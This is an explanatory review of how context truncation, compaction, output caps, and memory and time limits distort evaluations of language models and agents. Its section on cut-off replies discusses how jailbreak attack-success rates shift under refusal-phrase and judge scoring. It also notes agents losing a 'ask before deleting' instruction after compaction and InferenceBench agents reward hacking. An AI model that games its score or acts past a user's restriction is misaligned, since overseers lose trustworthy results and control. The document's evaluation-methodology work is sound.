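In *Chasing Shadows*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues looked for nine common problems in 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security. The papers came from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and then discussed their disagreements.

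The reviewers found context truncation in 24 papers, a third of the total. It affected all of 14 papers and part of another 4. In the remaining 6, the reviewers considered it likely but had no explicit evidence. Only 10 of the 24 papers discussed the problem, and none of those 10 were among the likely cases. Even so, researchers were more aware of truncation than of most other problems in the survey. Across all nine problems, papers discussed about 16% of the cases.

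Evertz and colleagues then measured how much text a small window would cut in vulnerability detection, where a model decides whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. Of the 15 papers on this task, 8 used at least one model with a window of 512 tokens or less. The researchers counted the tokens in every function labelled vulnerable in three public collections and compared the lengths with common window sizes.

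| Collection | Vulnerable functions | Over 512 tokens | Over 1,024 | Over 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 12,460 | 41.7% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 51.8% | 30.8% | 14.5% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 64.9% | 43.2% | 22.6% |

The paper's text gives the overall share of functions above 512 tokens as 49.3%. The mean of the three percentages is 52.8%, and pooling all the functions gives 50.5%, so "about half" is a fair summary.

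If truncation removes the flaw from a code sample and the model labels the rest as safe, the scorer counts an error, even though the label may be right for the code the model received. Evertz and colleagues give a real example, CVE-2014-2669, in which the line that causes an integer overflow (a number too large for its storage) lies outside a 512-token window.

The study measures the length of functions, but not how much truncation lowers scores. Some functions over the limit have their flaw near the start, so the flaw still reaches the model. Other flaws depend on code elsewhere in the program, so even the complete function is not enough to find them, and the researchers therefore call their percentages a lower bound. Truncation could cause more or fewer wrong answers than the number of functions it cuts. A window of 512 tokens is very small by current standards. Most of these functions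 would fit in Ollama's smallest default window, but an agent that reads whole files and keeps its earlier commands in the window would soon exceed that default.

### Compaction in long agent runs

Many harnesses use compaction because an agent's context grows at every step. When the conversation reaches a set length, the harness prompts the model to summarise it, deletes the original messages, and continues from the summary. It has to do this before the window is full, because the model needs the old text in its context to summarise it.

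Compaction can remove a standing instruction without any visible break in the conversation. Suppose a user tells an agent at the start to ask before deleting any file, and the agent then reads 100,000 tokens of file listings. A summary written to help finish the job will probably record which folders the agent has checked and which remain. If it omits the instruction, the agent continues the task with no sign of the restriction. An instruction in the system prompt is safer if the harness reinserts that prompt after each summary.

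An instruction is more likely to be lost the more times the context is summarised. If we assume it has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, independently of the others, its chance of surviving 14 is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. Fourteen summaries in one run is realistic. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on office and data tasks with several methods of managing context. With compaction at 100,000 tokens, runs by DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking averaged about 1.48 million tokens, enough to trigger roughly 14 summaries.

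Their results suggest that compaction had little effect on accuracy in this benchmark. Each model attempted 75 tasks in the version with 128,000 tokens of material. Accuracy rose from 10.7% to 13.3% for DeepSeek and from 21.3% to 24.0% for Google's Gemini-3-Flash, and fell from 38.7% to 36.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort. Each change amounts to two tasks and could easily be chance. Compaction began only at 200,000 tokens for Gemini and GPT-5.2, whose runs without it averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens, so many runs probably never triggered it. The benchmark also scores task completion, and an agent that lost a safety restriction could still complete its task.

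A lost instruction is harder to attribute when the model itself wrote the summary that omitted it. The model selected what to include, so the omission is partly its own conduct, and a user of the same agent would face the same risk. But the harness controlled when the summary was written and the prompt used to request it. An evaluator can fairly report that the agent broke the instruction. To claim that the model knowingly broke it, the evaluator would have to show that the instruction was still in the context then, which requires saving the summaries with the rest of the run.

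Users do not always learn that this has happened. Google's coding tool Antigravity displays a notice when its server clears the start of a long conversation. In the forum thread *The server cleared a prefix of the conversation*, one user complains that the agent then mixed up several conversations. In another thread, *Truncating warnings*, a user had stored an instruction for the agent to warn them when truncation began, but found that it did not work. According to a reply from Google's model Gemini, the system replaces old history with a summary, but a model's account of the software around it is weak evidence.

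### Long inputs that arrive whole

Models also have difficulty with long inputs even when nothing has been cut. LOCA-bench helps separate this difficulty from the effects of truncation because it keeps each task's instructions fixed and changes only the amount of material in the environment, from about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. In one task, the agent has to collect exam dates from course pages and emails, and the longer versions have more courses and messages. If a run exceeds a model's context window, the harness keeps the most recent tokens and removes the rest. The table compares the 8,000-token and 128,000-token versions.

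| Model | Context window | Average run at 128k | Accuracy at 8k | Accuracy at 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1,050k tokens | 101k tokens | 64.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Medium | 400k | 141k | 72.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 200k | 433k | 96.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 130k | 191k | 78.7% | 10.7% |

The average runs by Gemini and GPT-5.2 fit easily within their context windows, so truncation cannot explain most of their declines of 43 and 33 percentage points. The average runs by Claude and DeepSeek did not fit. Zeng and colleagues observe that Claude and DeepSeek used tools more often than the other models, and suggest that they had to fetch information again after the harness removed it. The lower scores of these two models at 128,000 tokens therefore reflect both truncation and any difficulty they have with long text. All the models ran at their maximum window,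 so the truncation came from the models' own limits rather than from a default setting.

Even for Gemini and GPT-5.2, a longer environment also contains more items to process, and an agent passes only if the final result is entirely correct. If it handles each item correctly 99% of the time, it will finish a 10-item task without error in 90% of attempts, but a 100-item task in only 37%. Part of the decline may therefore come from the amount of work rather than the length of the text.

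Reducing the text in the context window helped even when everything already fit. In one condition, the agent could write a program that called the tools and returned only the final result, so long intermediate outputs never entered the context. GPT-5.2 improved from 38.7% to 49.3%, although its average run already fit in the window. DeepSeek improved from 10.7% to 24.0%, and its average run fell to 103,000 tokens, below its limit. DeepSeek may have benefited from avoiding truncation, but GPT-5.2's gain shows the method also helps in other ways. For instance, a program can go through every page of a catalogue without relying on the model to continue.

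Individual runs can provide clearer evidence than averages. In one, the model correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46, so the error cannot be explained by the value never reaching the model. In another, the agent had to search a shop's catalogue of more than 200 products. It fetched the first 100, found no match, and stopped as if it had seen them all. The remaining products never reached the model, but this was the agent's failure because no server had removed them and the agent could have requested the next page.

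## Answers cut off before they end

The output cap can end a reply before the answer is complete. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because they generate long reasoning before the visible answer, and both usually count towards the cap. If the cap is 1,500 tokens and the reasoning takes 1,400, only 100 are left for the answer. If the reasoning takes all 1,500, the harness receives an empty reply.

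### One allowance for reasoning and answer

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, ran into this problem when they asked eleven models about disputed inventions such as the radio and the telephone. Under their usual cap of 1,500 tokens, GLM-5.1, a reasoning model from Z.ai, completed only about 23% of its answers, and MiniMax-M2.7 completed about 80%. The researchers then switched off reasoning for both models, raised MiniMax's cap to 3,000 tokens and collected the answers again. The share of complete answers rose to about 95% for GLM-5.1 and 99% for MiniMax-M2.7.

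This repair also changed what the study measured. The final comparison includes two models with their reasoning switched off, although users get GLM-5.1 with reasoning on by default. The difference may be small for a question about who invented the telephone, but on a mathematics benchmark, switching off reasoning could lower scores more than the truncation did. The cap may also have worked differently across models. Replies from ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite averaged 1,520 tokens, so the nominal cap of 1,500 cannot have applied to all the tokens counted.

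Other evaluators leave reasoning on and accept the failures. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge statements about contracts. Two small Qwen models, run locally, had 32,768 tokens for reasoning and final labels combined. If a model ran out of tokens before giving its labels, the researchers counted the reply as incorrect and described it as a failure of the tested configuration. That description is accurate, since the same model might have answered with a larger allowance. In one part of the study, each model judged 30 statements twelve times. The smaller Qwen model gave at least one invalid reply on 3 of the 30 statements and the larger one on 2, while the other eight systems had one such statement between them. Invalid replies can also have other causes, such as formatting errors.

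An evaluator can also stop the reasoning at a set point and ask the model to answer from its reasoning so far. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, did this with saved reasoning from seven models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was 65.5% after 500 tokens of reasoning, 71.7% after 1,500, 75.0% after 4,000 and 76.8% after 16,000, compared with 76.9% for the full runs. In a sample of 6,500 runs cut at 1,500 tokens, the models still chose the right option 56% of the time. With an ordinary cap, all of these runs would have ended without an answer and counted as wrong.

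Part of that 56% must come from guessing and from what the models know without reasoning, since they averaged 53.4% across the benchmarks with no reasoning. The effect of a cut also depends heavily on the task. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, stopping at 1,500 tokens lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 94.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same limit lowered it from 88.3% to 72.9%. An evaluator who checked a cap on MedQA and then used it for GPQA-Diamond would therefore badly underestimate the models' accuracy.

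Wang and colleagues also gave the end of the cut reasoning to Jev, a separate model that selects among options without writing text. Jev scored 75.8% at 1,500 tokens, about four points more than the original models, so the cut reasoning often contained enough to support a right answer that the original model did not give. But Jev scored 68.0% from the questions alone, so an evaluator who used it to complete cut runs would be measuring Jev as well as the model under test.

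### What a higher cap recovers

Raising the token cap tests how much a model lost to truncation. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B five times on 100 hard programming problems with a cap of 250,000 tokens, then rescored the same runs as if the cap had been 128,000. Because the text is identical up to the lower cap, chance variation between runs doesn't affect the comparison.

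| | 128k cap | 250k cap |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the cap | 150 of 500 | 124 of 500 |
| Runs with no code | 35 | 21 |
| Problems solved | 66.8% | 70.0% |
| Cost of one pass through the problems | $18.95 | $26.95 |

The higher cap raised the score by 3.2 points, or 16 runs out of 500, and increased the cost by about 42%. Most runs that reached the lower cap still contained an answer. Only 35 runs had no code for any reason, so at least 115 of the 150 cut-off runs had some. According to Gao and colleagues, the model had often found a solution and then kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens. A scorer that accepted only finished replies would have failed all 150.

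More tokens do not help a model that is stuck in a loop. Eight of the runs became unstable and used all 250,000 tokens without producing code. In one, the model repeated a single phrase 7,743 times. The higher cap made this fault clearer, because a reader who saw only the first 128,000 tokens might have assumed that the model needed more tokens.

Truncation also explains only a small part of the gap between Qwen and the strongest model in the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.4% with a single call at 128,000 tokens, 23.6 points above Qwen. Leaving out every Qwen run without code raises its score at the same cap to only 71.8%. Even this figure probably overstates Qwen's ability, because the problems where it ran out of tokens may be harder than the rest.

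Splitting the work into shorter calls had a much larger effect. Gao and colleagues built a harness in which fresh copies of the model plan the work, write code and save their notes to files, so no single call has to hold the whole attempt. With this harness, Qwen3.8-27B reached 92.4%, a gain of 25.6 points. It solved 28 of the 35 runs that had previously contained no code, which accounts for 5.6 points. Most of the gain, the other 20 points, came from runs that had already contained code. The harness also used about two and a half times as many output tokens.

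### Equal caps, unequal cuts

Models given the same token cap can differ in how often they finish their answers. In the single-call runs by Gao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both had a cap of 128,000 tokens. Qwen generated about 74,000 tokens per problem on average and reached the cap in 30% of its runs, while Terra generated about 2,700 and never reached it. A table that listed "128k" for both would not show that the cap affected only Qwen.

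Even without reasoning, a token limit can cut off some models' replies far more often than others'. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) asked nine models to write Markdown documents, with optional reasoning modes switched off and a limit of 7,168 tokens per reply. The limit cut off 503 of 4,179 replies (12%) from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one from Claude Sonnet 4 and none from GPT-4o. Gemini wrote two to three times as much as the other two models for the same prompts, and it sometimes repeated a character until it reached the limit.

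Lee and Kang capped answers at 7,168 tokens because that was the most that Gemma-2-9B, which they ran locally, could generate in its 8,000-token context window after reading the prompt. Gemma's window was the smallest in the study, but they applied the same cap to the hosted models. This made the settings equal, but it also limited Gemini's answers to the length that Gemma could fit in its window.

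Truncation also varied between tasks for the same model. In the main part of the study, the cap cut off 26.1% of Gemini's replies when the document had to contain Go code, 22.2% for JavaScript and only 2.2% for shell commands. Lee and Kang excluded these replies from their results, so Gemini's score is based on fewer Go documents than its rivals' scores. The excluded documents were also long, and a long document has more places for a formatting error, so Gemini may look better than it would have if it had finished them all. A smaller Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, lost 19.2% of its replies, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

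Some human languages also use up a token limit faster than others. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same questions in English and Norwegian. Three models had a limit of 1,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Haiku had 2,000, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used its default. English answers to English questions averaged 428 words and 614 tokens. Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions averaged 345 words but 804 tokens, because the tokenizer used for this count splits Norwegian words into more pieces. At these rates, 1,000 tokens hold about 700 words of English but about 430 of Norwegian.

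The collection program did not save stop reasons, so the researchers looked for replies that ended without final punctuation. They found 110 across all conditions.

| Language of question | Language of reply | Replies without final punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 14 |
| English | Norwegian | 18 |
| Norwegian | English | 20 |
| Norwegian | Norwegian | 58 |

About 11% of the Norwegian replies and 5% of the English ones lack final punctuation. This is only an indirect sign of truncation, since a complete reply can end in a heading or a list item, but the pattern is what we would expect from the token counts. All 13 such replies from DeepSeek V3, for example, were Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions. A safety test with the same cap could find less harmful detail in Norwegian simply because the replies contain fewer words.

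### How cut replies change safety labels

Truncation usually lowers the score in an ability test, but in a safety test it can push the score either way, depending on what the missing text contained and how the scorer labels what remains. Many tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) search the reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the phrases on its list. It also reports results from a model judge that rates how harmful the reply is. The table shows how a phrase search and a harmfulness judge would probably label three difficult replies.

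| Reply | Phrase rule: complete | Phrase rule: cut | Content judge: complete | Content judge: cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens like a refusal, then complies | Refusal | Refusal | Harmful | Refusal |
| Complies, then adds "I cannot recommend doing this" | Refusal | Attack succeeded | Harmful | Harmful, if enough detail remains |
| Empty, because reasoning used up the cap | Depends on the missing answer | Attack succeeded | Depends on the missing answer | Not harmful |

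When a reply opens like a refusal and then complies, truncation makes the model look safer to a judge that assesses content. Truncation doesn't change the label from a rule that searches for refusal phrases, because that rule wrongly labels even the complete reply a refusal. When a reply complies and then warns, truncation removes the warning phrase that triggered the rule, so the shortened reply is labelled more accurately. An evaluator who lowers the length limit and sees measured attack success rise could easily conclude that short replies are more dangerous, when the only change is that the warnings have been cut off.

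Empty replies are a worse problem because their score depends entirely on the scoring rule. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) also searches for refusal phrases, but it never counts a reply of fewer than 10 characters as a successful attack. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, complies with 20 and returns nothing for the other 20. Searching only for refusal phrases gives an attack success rate of 40%, and adding the minimum length lowers it to 20%. We can't tell from either rate what the model would have done with the 20 requests it didn't answer.

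The error grows when an attack gets several attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a procedure that counts an attack on a request as successful if any of its replies contains no listed refusal phrase. One attack in that study repeatedly rewrites the request and ends with five versions. If 5% of all replies were empty, independently of each other, at least one of the five would be empty in 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of cases. The measured success rate would then be about 23% for a model that refused every time it answered.

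A judge model and a human can disagree more often about replies that are cut off. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared small chat models with their compressed copies and limited replies to 128 tokens, or about 500 characters. In one test, the harness supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and the model continued from there. A judge model and a human then labelled the replies, and disagreed on 27.9% of those that reached the cap and 12.9% of those that ended before it.

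In most of the disagreements, the human found harm and the judge did not. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found harm in an estimated 21.1% of replies and the human in 38.3%. Many of the model's replies opened like a refusal and then began to comply, and the cap cut them off at about that point. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the text itself contained harmful content, whereas the human also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. It is reasonable to judge only the text the user received, as the judge did, or to predict the rest of the reply, as the human did.

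The gap between 27.9% and 12.9% does not isolate the effect of the cap. Replies that end within 128 tokens may include many plain refusals, which are easy to label, while replies that reach the cap are more likely to mix refusal and compliance. The human labels also come from one person, the study's author. When Kaya tripled the cap on 150 prompts, the difference between the original and compressed Qwen2.5-3B remained. This suggests that truncation did not create the difference, but the measured rate of harm in each build still depends on how a labeller treats unfinished replies.

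Benchmark designers have tried to make attack success rates more comparable by fixing the scorer. According to *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), the benchmarks *HarmBench* (2024), which has 510 harmful behaviours, and StrongREJECT each prescribe a single evaluator, so one group can't use a phrase list while another uses a model judge. But a shared evaluator can't score text that the harness never collected, so groups also need the same cap on output length. Short caps are still in use. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws*, for example, generated 512 tokens per prompt in its attacks on hosted models.

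Evaluators can also tell a judge how to treat truncated replies. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) used replies that end after 150 tokens. Its judge, which checks whether a reply is meaningful rather than broken, is told to accept one that was giving real content when it stopped. An opening such as "Sure, I can help" with nothing after it still counts as invalid, even if truncation might explain why. These instructions prevent the judge from mistaking an unfinished sentence for nonsense, but a reply that counts as valid might have been judged invalid if it had been cut off a few words earlier.

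### Token limits in the Tower of Hanoi

A well-known dispute about reasoning models was partly about the length of their answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles of increasing size and reported that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain point. Lawsen replied in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test's format caused at least some of the failures.

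The main example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. If a model needs 10 tokens to write a move and has a cap of 64,000 tokens, it can write out the full solution for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not for 13 (81,910 tokens).

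| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Full lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

With 13 or more disks, no model could write out the full list of moves, however well it reasoned. With 12, the list fits once and leaves about 23,000 tokens for reasoning. A model that listed every move in its reasoning and again in its answer would need 81,900 tokens, so the cap is a plausible cause of failure there too. The cap is a poor explanation for failure at eight disks, where the model could write out the entire solution 25 times before running out of tokens.

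The reported collapse began at seven and eight disks. *The Illusion of Thinking* also examined where the models first made a wrong move. With eight disks, this happened around move 40 of 255, about 400 tokens into the list. With about 10 disks, it usually happened within the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves. A cap removes the end of a reply, so it cannot cause a wrong move near the beginning. In response to the objection about larger puzzles, the paper dropped the Tower of Hanoi results for more than 12 disks.

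The cap would matter far more if the model repeated the full move sequence at every step, as *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) assumes in an estimate that follows Lawsen. The answer's length would then grow with the square of the number of moves. At 10 tokens a move, six disks would need 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 63) = 20,160 tokens and seven would need 81,280, so the cap would fall exactly where the collapse began. However, when *Limits of Emergent Reasoning* tested models on the puzzle with a budget of 30,000 tokens, it found no truncated replies. It concluded that the models used fewer tokens than this estimate predicts and that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

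The models' token use also fits poorly with simple truncation. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the models in the original study used far fewer tokens once the puzzles became too hard. If the cap had been stopping them, their token use should have risen to the limit and stayed there. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the models reduced their effort. A model might also give up on a list because it expects the list to be too long, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts when it underestimated its remaining context. In that case, the limit would have caused the failure without cutting off the answer, and token counts alone cannot rule this out.

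Lawsen's strongest evidence concerns the largest puzzles. In a test he calls preliminary, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, with replies of under 5,000 tokens. A model's failure to list all 32,767 moves is therefore no evidence that it doesn't know the method. But the program is a standard exercise that the models had probably seen in training, and writing it is a different task from carrying out the moves without a mistake. The result therefore does not explain the errors on the eight-disk puzzle, which takes only 255 moves.

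A separate flaw affected River Crossing, another of the puzzles, in which a group must cross a river in a small boat. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, some starting positions had no solution. No number of tokens would have let a model solve those, and a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would presumably have received no credit. Both follow-up studies date from 2025, so neither covers the models released in 2026.

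## Memory and time limits on agents

An agent's commands run in a sandbox with a fixed amount of memory, and the whole run usually has a time limit. Reaching either limit ends the run, even if the agent was one command away from finishing.

### How a container enforces memory

Most sandboxes are containers. A container is a set of programs with its own files and its own share of a machine's memory and processors, and many can run on one machine. An evaluator can give each container two memory settings, a guaranteed amount and a kill level. The machine reserves the guaranteed amount in advance, and the system forcibly ends the container's work if its memory use reaches the kill level. Between the two, the container can use any spare memory on the machine.

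If both settings have the same value, a momentary spike above it ends the run. Suppose both are 2 GB, and the agent needs 1.5 GB except for half a second of compiling, when it needs 2.2 GB. The container is killed during compilation. With a kill level of 6 GB, the compiler would finish and memory use would fall back to 1.5 GB. A log that samples memory once a minute would probably miss the spike, so to the evaluator the container would appear to have been killed with a quarter of its memory free.

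Unlike a container that runs out of memory, one that needs more than its share of the processors normally just runs more slowly, so the shortage shows up later as a timeout.

A machine with more processor cores can cause memory failures. Build tools often start one compile job for each core they detect, and inside a container they may detect all of the machine's cores even though the container's memory limit is small. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that parallel builds in caffe-cifar-10, a task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, ran out of memory until Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, limited the number of cores the task could detect. Z.ai repaired the environments of all 89 tasks and reports that this alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Not all of that gain came from fixing memory failures, because Z.ai also installed a program whose absence had crashed the agent.

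### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic found the problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match those on the official leaderboard. It ran the tasks on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, and used each task's recommended resources as both the guaranteed amount and the limit above which a container was killed. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard used another sandbox provider, which let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

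In the experiment published in February 2026, Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap. It used the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

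The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the resources had no effect. Errors fell at every step, but the score hardly changed between 1x and 3x, because most runs that crashed would have failed anyway.

Above 3x, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from an error had passed, that would explain only 1.6 points of the gain. More than half of the gain must therefore come from runs that failed at 3x without an infrastructure error but would have passed with more resources. Anthropic attributes this to approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive test suites. The tasks rstan-to-pystan (translating a statistical model between programming languages) and compile-compcert (building a compiler) clearly benefited.

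This is why Anthropic treats 3x as the boundary. Extra memory up to that point makes the test more reliable by preventing accidental kills, but any more makes the test easier. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both memory settings for each task, with the kill level just high enough that scores at the two settings differ only by noise.

The boundary is inexact. A 2-point difference that is within noise could still be real, and if an evaluator runs only a few trials, the results will be so noisy that almost any kill level passes the check. Anthropic acknowledges that the right multiple also depends on the benchmark.

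A tight memory limit can favour one model's default approach over another's. In the task bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Both approaches can solve the task when memory is plentiful, so the memory level at which the container is killed determines whether the test separates these models.

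The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and varied the memory up to five times the baseline. The score rose steadily with memory, but at the highest setting it was only 1.54 percentage points above the baseline, or about 35 more successful runs out of 2,270. Anthropic gives no p-value for this difference. It expected a smaller effect because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources.

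Gian Segato, who wrote the post, works for Anthropic, whose models compete on these leaderboards. The company repeated the main experiment with other Claude models and found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. It says the trends seem to hold for other developers' models but it has not tested them rigorously. Its advice to distrust leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings match is therefore based mainly on results from Claude models.

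*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* gives some support from several models, but their gain of 5 to 10 points came from removing both the time limit and the memory limit. Most of that gain came from five tasks, which make up 5.6% of the benchmark, so a model that went from never solving them to always solving them would gain 5.6 points.

Time was probably the tighter limit for at least two of the five, gpt2-codegolf and torch-pipeline-parallelism. Version 2.1 of the benchmark gave both more memory and changed nothing else about them, and their average pass rates rose only slightly, from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0% respectively. *Dissecting model behavior* lists both among the tasks that repeatedly timed out and that agents solved reliably without the limits. The two studies used different sets of agents, so this comparison is only suggestive.

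### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Contributors of tasks to Terminal-Bench 2.0 based resource limits on their own use, and some limits were so tight that even the reference solution reached them. Version 2.1 raised these limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grading program needed. The reference solution now fits, but an agent that has to find a solution may first try several approaches that need more resources.

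Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, adopted Anthropic's method. The maintainers ran the tasks with ample headroom and then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. They also gave every task the same eight-hour timeout, which frontier models now rarely or never reach.

Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output cap. A refusal comes from the model or from a provider's filter, so more memory or time would not prevent it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes reached both the output cap and the eight-hour timeout. The maintainers had not enabled a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens. They think it might have helped, so Sonnet 5 might have scored higher with it.

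Segato devised the calibration method and ran the calibration for version 4.0, so the new release is not an independent check of his results. The maintainers treat resources as part of the test. Under their numbering rules, any change to an agent's resources requires a new major version and new runs, so scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are not directly comparable.

### How a timeout turns speed into ability

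The duration of an agent run is roughly

time = tokens generated / tokens per second + time for commands + time spent waiting.

Suppose a model needs to generate 40,000 tokens to solve a task, and the limit is 15 minutes. The table shows how long generating them takes on three machines that produce identical text.

| Speed | Generation only | With 5 minutes of commands | Result under a 15-minute limit, with commands |
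|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 33.3 minutes | 38.3 minutes | Fail |
| 50 tokens per second | 13.3 minutes | 18.3 minutes | Fail |
| 150 tokens per second | 4.4 minutes | 9.4 minutes | Pass |

A reader who compares the first and last rows might wrongly conclude that the model on the slow machine cannot solve the task. This mistake matters most in comparisons between local and hosted models, because a modest graphics card may generate text several times more slowly than a provider's hardware. Terminal-Bench's eight-hour limit allows 4.3 million tokens at 150 tokens per second but only 576,000 at 20. The limit rarely affects hosted frontier models, but it could stop a slow local one.

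*Benchmarks as Software* measured the effect of time limits by extending them to as much as 32 times their standard length. Under the standard limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed runs ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's agent program Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, the agent program from its developer OpenAI, than with terminus-2, the benchmark's basic agent program. Most of that gap disappeared with the longer limit. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex mainly made the models faster, which looked like a large gain in capability under the standard limit.

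Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B solved more tasks with longer time limits, but they levelled off below the strongest models. At the longest limit, almost no runs timed out except those of the Qwen models. Time limits therefore explain few of Gemma's remaining failures, although Gemma might have solved more tasks with a different agent program.

Evaluators often combine several limits. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) gave every model at most 250 steps and two hours for each SWE-bench task, and counted a run that exceeded the time limit as unresolved. Under these limits, a model that averages more than 28.8 seconds per step runs out of time before it can use all 250 steps. A model that takes 40 seconds per step, for example, has to stop after 180.

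A model's speed can also change without any change to the model. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this formally. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer's desktop, warns that its reported times reflect the providers' service at the time of the test. An outside evaluator who repeats a test a month later could therefore get a different number of timeouts.

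Agents can also do worse with more time, so the longest possible limit is not necessarily the best. *InferenceBench* (2026) asks agents to make a language model's serving software faster. The researchers gave three Claude models 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours and reported worse results at longer budgets, partly because more final runs failed or were invalid. Agents with more time had more opportunities to make fragile late changes or overwrite a configuration that already worked. Some runs also showed signs of reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the measurement instead of doing the task. An evaluator who tests only with a short limit may miss bad behaviour that appears late in a run.

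### Clocks that exclude waiting

An ordinary timeout uses wall-clock time, so delays at the provider and repeated requests count against the agent, as described earlier.

Inspect, the framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helps to develop, offers a "working limit" as an alternative to a wall-clock limit. According to AISI's *Setting Limits*, a working limit excludes time spent waiting for a connection, retrying failed requests, or waiting for a person to approve an action. An agent that works for 9 minutes and waits another 12 because of a rate limit would fail under a 15-minute wall-clock limit but finish within a 10-minute working limit.

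The working limit excludes time a hosted model spends waiting in a busy queue, but it does not correct for the slower generation of a local model running on a slow GPU. When the slow machine in the table above takes 33 minutes to write 40,000 tokens, all 33 minutes count as working time.

Inspect's measure of working time can also be too low or too high. Inspect does not count the time an agent spends waiting to retry a rejected request, even if a program keeps running in the sandbox, so part of a long computation may be left out. For some providers, including Azure AI, Inspect cannot separate a successful request from the retries made by the provider's software, so working time includes those retries. Two hosted models with the same working limit may therefore still lose different amounts of working time because of their providers. AISI recommends also setting a longer wall-clock limit,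 for example 30 minutes alongside a 10-minute working limit, because a run can otherwise continue far beyond its working limit.

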